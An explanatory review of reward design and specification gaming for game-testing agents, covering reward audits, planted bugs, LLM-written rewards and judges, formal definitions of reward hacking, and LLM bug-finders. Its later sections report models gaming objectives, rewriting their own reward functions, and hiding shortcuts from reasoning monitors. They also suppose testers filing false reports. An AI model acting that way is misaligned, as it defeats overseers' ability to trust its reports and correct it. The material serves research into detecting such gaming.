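Knox and colleagues also calculate how likely success must be before a gamble is worth taking. Suppose the jump from the crate sometimes fails, and the agent falls into a pit on move 6, which costs 5 and ends the episode. With the key bonus at 1, the intended route returns 4.6, a successful jump 5.9 and a failed one −3.0. The jump pays only if its chance of success is above

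(4.6 + 3.0) / (5.9 + 3.0) ≈ 85%

A shortcut that works 80% of the time would be a serious defect in the game, but this agent would have no incentive to use it. Removing the penalty for falling lowers the success rate above which the agent would benefit from the shortcut to 78%, and removing the key bonus as well lowers it to 66%.

The driving rewards had the opposite fault. Knox and colleagues estimated how often a car could crash before each reward function favoured leaving it parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American teenager, and the most cautious would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

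Both calculations take little effort, but they cover only the playthroughs somebody thinks of. They also can't show whether an agent will learn the behaviour the reward favours.

### Logging each term separately

With the key bonus at 3, an agent that takes the key and stays in the tower scores 2.2, and an agent that leaves without the key on move 15 scores 2.3. A designer who sees only these totals could not tell the agents apart. If the designer logged each reward separately, they would see that all of the first agent's positive reward came from the key bonus and all of the second agent's came from the exit.

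Knox recommends plotting the return from the task reward alone beside the return that includes shaping. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the agent is probably exploiting a shaping term. Many researchers do not publish enough data for readers to make this comparison. Of the eight driving papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only three reported any return. Most used other measures, such as collisions, so readers could not easily tell whether a crash came from a bad reward or poor training.

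The log should record the rewards that the learning algorithm actually receives, because training software often limits, or clips, large values. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for arriving.

Logging each reward term separately can also show when two terms measure the same thing. For example, a driving reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs, and so penalise the agent twice for the same damage.

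A log can't show terms that are missing from the reward function. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten reward functions for driving and judged that each left out at least one thing that matters, from a list that included fuel use and the passengers' experience. They admit that this judgement was highly subjective.

### Planted bugs that earn no reward

An agent can collect every reward term as intended and still miss bugs, as the novelty-only agents did in the CCPT experiment. Testers can detect this by planting bugs and counting how many the agent finds, provided that the agent is not rewarded for reaching them, as RELINE was in its first two games.

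A small set of planted bugs gives only a rough estimate of an agent's detection rate. If the agent finds eight out of ten, its true rate for bugs of that kind could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. The tester should also run the agent on a clean copy of the level to see how often the oracle raises a false alarm.

A designer who adjusts the reward after every score on a set of planted bugs will gradually fit it to those bugs. It helps to keep some planted bugs back until the reward is final. Even then, the score covers only the kinds of bug that someone thought to plant, so a studio should base the planted bugs on its own past bug reports where it can.

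### Watching the highest-reward episodes

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, then revises it based on how the trained agent behaves. On tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers who rated videos of the agents judged all nine unnatural. The agents flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

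The researchers scripted two more controllers by hand to check whether this was a quirk of training. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, and anyone who compared methods by score alone would have missed it.

Strange movement may be exactly what a game test is meant to find. To check whether the reward encourages it, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the recorded episode as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, then comparing the two returns. If the original earns more, the reward encourages the behaviour. Someone still has to decide whether the defect is in the game or the reward, because jumping from the crate and juggling the key would both earn more than the edited versions. RAID's hockey strategies need human review for the same reason.

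Video also leaves things out. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters' judgements of whether an agent had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score on simple tabletop tasks (0.78) but poorly on the humanoid tasks (0.26). Some camera angles hid the outcome, so the researchers had to render those clips again. A game recording may also omit the inventory or frame times, so the viewer should have the logs open too.

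It is worth watching some low-reward episodes as well, since that is where traps show up.

### Repairs that suit only one algorithm

After finding a fault, most designers change a number in the reward function and train the agent again. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how this habit affects rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

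The experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps it spends fed, out of 200. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

The researchers trained agents with 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Agents trained with one function were fed for fewer than 21,000 of 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.99, but for more than 86,000 when it was 0.8. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons.

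They also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Two problems were common:

- *Overfitting.* Of the 22 participants that the researchers could assess, 15 had tried an earlier reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a function that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with it.
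- *Rewarding the wrong task.* When food and water were in opposite corners, 53% of the submitted functions had a best policy that failed the task. Most of them worked when the corners were adjacent.

The measure of overfitting is rather strict, since a participant might have chosen a reward that worked well with their own algorithm and settings. The second problem is more serious because no algorithm can fix it. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, because an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 at every step and never risks the long, thirsty walk back from the food. Most participants (83%) ranked situations in this way, which seems sensible, but only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.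 Adding up the rewards in two imagined playthroughs would have exposed the mistake.

Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two rewards, a task reward that states the task and a training reward that helps the algorithm learn. Designers can then tune the training reward freely and judge every agent by the task reward. Knox and colleagues would also allow designers to change the task reward if watching an agent changes their mind about what the task is. A studio should repeat the audit if it switches algorithms or changes the discount factor, since the reward may no longer work.

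Trial and error removes obvious faults, but subtle ones are more likely to survive. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the published driving rewards, and suspect the designers had already noticed and removed them.

### Rewards written by language models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward. Most of their tasks were small grid levels. In DoorKey-8×8, which is much like the castle, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote the reward functions. They found two main faults:

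- *Reward flooding.* Small payments accumulate until they outweigh the task. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as a reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.
- *Misreading the interface.* The model confused the game's numbered actions or asked for information that the game does not supply.

In one repair method, an agent trains for 500 episodes with the new reward, and a program then checks the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting shaping rewards without doing the task. The model can revise its reward function up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten full training runs.

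| Level | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After warnings and revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revising the reward made a very large difference on the two levels with keys and doors. On the other two levels, the agents did best with no reward shaping.

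The specific warnings may have contributed little to the improvement. The prompt for revisions also contained a general list of common faults, which the prompt for the first attempt lacked. When the researchers kept that list but removed the warnings, DoorKey-8×8 still reached 87.6%, compared with 68.6% when they removed both.

Wang and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison, using three language models on two levels. Both sides started from the same reward function, and the model had the list of faults and a full description of the interface from the beginning. Revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only ten runs per comparison and widely varying results, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But the easiest repair seems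 to be a good description at the start, since none of the functions the researchers evaluated with the full description misread the interface.

The alarm for high reward and low success is also sometimes wrong. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the alarm raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because it had led the model to change rewards that already worked. On simulated running tasks, which have no success signal, the program recorded a success rate of zero and a reward of around 2,000. It therefore raised a false alarm every time, and the model kept removing useful reward terms.

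An agent that explores a map for coverage has no success signal, so a studio would need a different alarm for it. The alarm would also miss the fault in the castle's key bonus of 3, because the agent there leaves by the gate every time and so has a perfect success rate, even though the crate goes unreported.

### Letting a model judge the agents

When success is hard to define, a model can compare agents with one another. Ma and colleagues did this in *Gran Turismo 7*. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, then compared the agents in pairs using video and driving data. The next round started from the winner and a person's comments on it.

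The researchers compared the final agents with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, which was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. In three of the ten runs, the final agent finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When the system wrote only one reward per round, with no judge, this happened in one of ten runs. The comparison slightly favoured GT Sophy, because the limits on collisions and leaving the track came from GT Sophy's training runs.

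Ten people who knew the game also judged pairs of agents. They agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the model's judgments matched theirs 74% of the time. When the model had only video, that figure fell to 63%, even though the people had also seen only the video. A studio that uses such a model as a judge should therefore give it the game's data as well.

To save training time, the system also tried to discard bad reward functions before training, using the agreement score described earlier. This method needed about 100 past comparisons to do clearly better than guessing, but each run collected at most 40.

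The judge favored fast, fair driving, so it would presumably mark down an agent that found an illegal shortcut, even though that is what a tester would most want to see. A studio would have to write the judge's instructions to fit the question its test is meant to answer, then compare the judge's choices with those of real testers.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

A wrong judgement does less harm if it affects only a potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a small vision-language model compares two images of a robot's workspace with a short description of the goal and picks the image closer to that goal. A neural network learns a score from many of these choices, and the program converts the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the agent still gains by taking the last step.

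When comparing pairs of images, the model's accuracy on seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the same side would get about 50%. On four of the tasks, it picked the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. Asking about each pair in both orders is an easy way to detect this bias.

The researchers also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. The agents learned faster when at least 60% of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, they fell behind at first but still learned the task. Using the learned score directly as a reward was riskier, and it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

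All these tasks used robot arms, so the accuracy could be quite different for game screenshots. A single image may also leave out something important, such as whether the character is carrying the key. Like any potential, this one can't correct a faulty task reward.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

These repairs all aim to produce a better reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead accept that the written reward will be imperfect and change how the agent interprets it. They point out that designers usually make sure a reward works in the particular situations they have in mind. The agent should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and be careful in new ones.

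Suppose the designer wrote the castle's reward for levels with no water, and a new level has a pool on the shortest route. The agent can wade through the pool and get out in six moves, for a return of 5.9, or take the dry route in ten moves, for a return of 3.9. Taken literally, the reward favours wading. But the designer would have written the same reward whether or not they minded the agent getting wet, because they were writing it for levels without water.

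If the designer did mind, they might have set a penalty of 4 for entering the water on the third move, which would lower the return for wading to 2.7. If both possibilities are equally likely, wading returns 4.3 on average, still more than the 3.9 for the dry route. An agent that plans for the worse case compares 2.7 with 3.9 and takes the dry route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that risk-averse planning of this kind can reduce harmful side effects and reward exploitation.

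Booth and colleagues' results support the idea, since many of their participants' rewards worked in easy layouts but failed in harder ones. But the method relies on the reward being right in the situations the designer considered. If the reward already included the key bonus of 3 when the designer tested the original castle, the agent would infer that fetching the key was part of what the designer wanted.

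Caution is also a drawback in a tester, because unknown bugs are likely to be in unfamiliar places. An agent that avoids the pool will never discover that the player can fall through its bottom. A studio could use the same calculation to list the situations that the written reward leaves open, then ask the designer about each one before sending the agent in.

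## Do more capable agents, including language-model testers, game their objectives less?

An agent that learns only from its reward probably needs a more carefully designed reward as it becomes more capable, because a better learner is also better at finding whatever behavior earns reward. Language models may be an exception, since they can be given written instructions and have already learned something about what a bug is.

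### When a proxy leaves nothing to exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy would be safe however hard an agent pursued it. They compare two reward functions, such as the proxy and the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one of them, and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

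J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an agent that improves its proxy return can never reduce its true return.

Suppose a tester wants to find bugs, but the proxy reward counts places visited. The table gives invented figures for three policies and a fourth that mixes two of them.

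| Policy | Places visited | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route | 10 | 0 |
| Tries odd actions in a few rooms | 20 | 4 |
| Walks everywhere | 60 | 5 |
| Tosses a coin, then takes the shortest route or walks everywhere | 35 on average | 2.5 on average |

Both measures rank the first three policies in the same order, so with only those three the proxy is unhackable. Adding the coin-tossing policy makes it hackable, because that policy visits more places than the one that tries odd actions but finds fewer bugs.

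The odd-action policy is 20% of the way from the worst policy to the best in places visited, but 80% of the way in bugs found. So if the coin picks "walk everywhere" with any probability between 20% and 80%, the mixture on average visits more places than the odd-action policy but finds fewer bugs. The only way to rule this out is for every policy to be the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both measures, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically.

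Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually make a random choice at each step rather than a single one at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for these agents. If two rewards are unhackable over all such policies, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

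Restricting the policies to a finite list does help. For any true reward, and any finite list in which at least two policies behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. For the first three policies in the table, a reward of 1 for visiting more than 50 places is such a proxy. It gives the first two the same return and the third a higher one, so it never reverses their ranking by bug count. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the one a designer has written may still be hackable.

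Even a reward that simply counts completed tasks can favor the wrong outcome. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot gets 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. This reward is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. But if the third is worth 3, the robot earns more for cleaning the first two than for cleaning only the third, which the owner would prefer. A tester that earns 1 per bug has the same problem when two minor glitches matter less than one crash.

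Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because a pair of rewards can be hackable due to policies that no agent would ever learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy under which the two rewards are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the best policy under the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. If a studio's existing bots find 4 bugs and the agent that visits the most places finds 5, the proxy is not hackable under this definition. The looser definition is probably more useful for most studios.

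### Larger networks and sudden drops

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests what happens when a more capable agent pursues a faulty proxy. The paper defines nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some proxies give the right goals the wrong weights, some measure the wrong quantity, and one measures the right quantity in only part of the road network.

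They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training in *Riverraid*, finer control of acceleration in traffic, and more COVID testing, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections.

More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and with four of those it fell suddenly once the agent passed some threshold. In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy was the cars' average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a busy highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the highway, but left the people in the stopped car unable to continue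 their journey.

A studio that tunes its reward on a small, fast network could find that the full-sized network exploits it. Measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not be a reliable way to predict this, because in most of Pan and colleagues' tasks the two were positively correlated even where agents exploited the proxy.

Greater capability was not always harmful. In *Riverraid*, the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. One proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally did better on both this proxy and the game's own score. Some agents, however, found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. A game tester would want to know about this bug, although Pan and colleagues were studying rewards.

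#### Coding models show the opposite trend

*SpecBench* (2026) tested language models that write software. The models could check their work against one set of tests, and the researchers then scored the programs on a second set that the models had not seen. Almost all the models did very well on the visible tests. Scores dropped less on the unseen tests for stronger models than for weaker ones, but even the strongest scored lower than on the visible tests.

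One likely reason for the difference is that Pan and colleagues' networks learned about the task only through the proxy, while the coding models also had a written specification, and stronger models are better at working out its purpose. This favours language models as testers, because a studio can tell them what it wants to know. But the evidence is only a trend across models on coding tasks, and because a gap remains, a studio still needs tests that the model has not seen.

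### How well do language models find bugs?

Language models can test games themselves as well as write rewards for other agents. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, a tester for online role-playing games. TITAN keeps a memory of what it has tried, and people help decide whether a suspected bug is real. Luo and colleagues report that it completed its tasks in 95% of 100 runs on two commercial games and found four previously unknown bugs.

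*GBQA* contains 30 small games with 124 known bugs. The best model in its published results, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48% of them when it could read the design documents and source code, and 35% when it could only play. It had up to 500 actions per game. Bugs that a model could spot from a single observation mostly turned up within 300 actions, but it was still finding new long-range inconsistencies near the end.

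Newer models have done better on a different test. Maniar and Banatt built 48 groups of quests, each with one clean version and one containing a planted bug. The bugs include broken quests, misleading directions, and a key item that drops 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. The tester cannot read the game's source code or the list of bugs. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, can read both and judges each report from the saved evidence.

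| Tester | Planted bugs found, of 48 | Reports filed | False reports | Other real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 74 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 67 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 56 | 6 | 10 |

Of the two models that found the most planted bugs, one made the fewest false reports and the other made the most, so in this small sample skill at finding bugs did not predict accuracy in reporting them. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra and Argon had 45 minutes for each trial and the other two models had 30. The judge was also one of three testers from the same company, and Luo and colleagues warn that language models may prefer their own output.

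### Where the objective sits now

None of these testers needs a reward function during the test. The model gets its instructions from a prompt, and its score comes from a judge or a list of known bugs. The model's earlier training also affects how it tests. If that training rewarded answers that looked thorough, for example, the model might file long, confident reports whether or not it had found anything.

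The prompt usually asks the tester to finish a quest as well as report problems, so a model could falsely claim to have finished. Maniar and Banatt guard against this by counting a quest as complete only when the game engine records it. A model could still escape a difficult quest by reporting a bug that blocks progress, because such a report immediately ends the trial. Maniar and Banatt describe no case of this.

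#### Counting only the bugs found

Scoring rules can also reward bad reports. *GBQA* scores a tester by the share of known bugs it finds and subtracts nothing for false reports. *GBQA* argues that a missed bug may reach customers, while people can easily filter out a false report.

Suppose a game has ten bugs. One tester files six reports, all correct, and another files 200, of which seven are correct. The second tester gets the higher score, but somebody has to filter out its 193 incorrect reports. This filtering can be a lot of work even when the tester has no incentive to pad its list. A testing agent collected 378 candidate bugs for *GBQA*, and professional testers rejected 254 of them.

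A penalty for false reports has to be the right size. If a correct report earns 1 point and a false one loses 1, the tester gains from reporting only when it is more than 50% sure. A studio that would rather check ten false reports than miss one bug should give 10 points for a correct report and subtract 1 for a false one. The tester then gains from reporting whenever it is more than 1/11, or about 9%, sure.

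#### Scoring the game instead of the tester

Some systems use a tester's results to improve the game, which increases the optimization pressure on the score. *PlayCoder* (2026) describes a generated game that passed its standard unit tests but was unplayable. A coding model whose only objective was to pass those tests would have had no incentive to fix the game.

Luo and colleagues describe a comparison of judges on 100 games built by AI agents, using human labels of whether particular behaviours worked. Checks that ran inside the game had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on working and on broken behaviours) of 93%, while a model that watched video had 78%. An agent that revised its game until the video judge approved would therefore have more judging errors to exploit than one that relied on the in-game checks.

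*PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) tried to make games more engaging by using an AI player's improvement as a proxy for a person's sense of mastery. The player watches the screen, makes ten attempts of up to a minute each, and reports what it has learned. A second agent then changes the game so that practice helps more. With the player at the highest of three intelligence settings, its average improvement over the attempts was 21.9 percentage points greater in the revised games than in the originals. At the lowest setting, the difference was 2.7 points.

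Cheng openly assumes that people learn these games in a similar way. Even if they do, the proxy could fail, because making the first attempts worse leaves more room for improvement. Suppose a player used to improve from 60 points to 80. If an obscure new rule lowers the first score to 30 and the final score is still 80, the improvement grows from 20 points to 50 without the game becoming more enjoyable. Cheng's instructions partly guard against this by requiring the revised game to stay visually clear and give players meaningful choices.

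### Why Play2Code hides its rubric

In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built Play2Code, a system in which one agent writes a browser game and another tests it. The tester sees only the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. It sends back a summary and a list of fixes, and the coding agent decides which to make. They repeat this for up to five rounds.

A separate model, GPT-5.5, then plays the finished game and marks it against a rubric, a list of behaviours the game should show, such as enemies moving towards the player. People wrote all 1,548 rubric items for the 200 games, and the tester never sees the rubrics.

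If the tester could see the rubric, its list of fixes could tell the coding agent exactly what the final judge would check. The coding agent could then raise the score by repairing only those items and leaving the rest of the game broken. With the rubric hidden, the tester has to look for whatever is wrong with the game. Studios that hold back some planted bugs until the reward is final do so for the same reason.

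Games built this way passed 66.8% of the rubric items on average. Games from a system that ran and inspected them without playing them passed 52.2%, and games written in a single attempt with no testing passed 29.7%. The judge agreed with human markers on 87.9% of items, nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another (91.4%). Two other models ranked the three methods in the same order when they judged games written by GPT-5.4.

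Even when the rubric is hidden, the coding agent writes the guide that tells the tester how the game should work, so it could describe a missing feature as a deliberate omission. The tester can also end the process early by reporting with high confidence that it has completed the game, so a lenient tester could let a poor game through. Huang and colleagues report neither problem. The final judge might catch both, because its rubric comes from people, but it sees the game only after the last revision.

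Luo and colleagues also suggest that when any system revises its work to satisfy a judge, the improvement should appear in situations not used during the revision, in checks that run inside the game, and in human reviews.

### Telling a mistake from gaming

An agent can file a false bug report by mistake rather than to raise its score. Huang and colleagues inspected 50 recordings of their agents playing and judged that the agent had understood the game and played it properly in 46. In one kind of failure, the agent overlooked a small, faint button that a person could see and concluded that the game could not start. In a platform game, an agent kept missing a jump and could not tell whether the game allowed too little time or its own reactions were too slow.

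Better visual perception and faster reactions should reduce these mistakes, but they would not remove any incentive to file false reports that the scoring created. A studio could test for such an incentive by running the same model on bug-free levels with two prompts, one asking it to report any problems and the other adding that its score depends on the number of reports. If only the second prompt produced many false reports, the scoring would be the likely cause.

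None of these game-testing studies reports a model that invented bugs to raise its score, but few were designed to look for this. Luo and colleagues describe an invalid result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where one system's developer reported a perfect run that came from a leak of the games' source code. Regardless of the model's intent, the score no longer measured how well it could work out a game by playing. A similar leak in a test with planted bugs could reveal the bugs to the tester, so Maniar and Banatt block access to the source code.

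### Specification gaming by language models

Studies outside game testing give firmer evidence that language models exploit their objectives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in small grid levels with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Even without training on these levels, the models systematically earned high visible rewards while doing worse on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the level, so a good score on a hidden objective can also mislead.

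Specification gaming can also take the form of small preferences. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes the example of a customer-service model that sends a rating link more often to friendly customers, who are likely to rate it highly. A game-testing agent might similarly focus on features where a judge usually accepts its reports. Even if each report were accurate, the studio would get a distorted picture of the game.

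*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that models can clearly game their objectives, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. It reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, without any training to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

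Punishing a model for talking about shortcuts can make them harder to detect. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

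A studio that trains its own tester could make the same mistake by lowering the reward for every run in which the model's reasoning mentions skipping a step. Such mentions would probably become rarer, but the model might still skip steps. It is safer to leave the reasoning out of the reward and check the final report against the game's own record of where the tester went and what it did.
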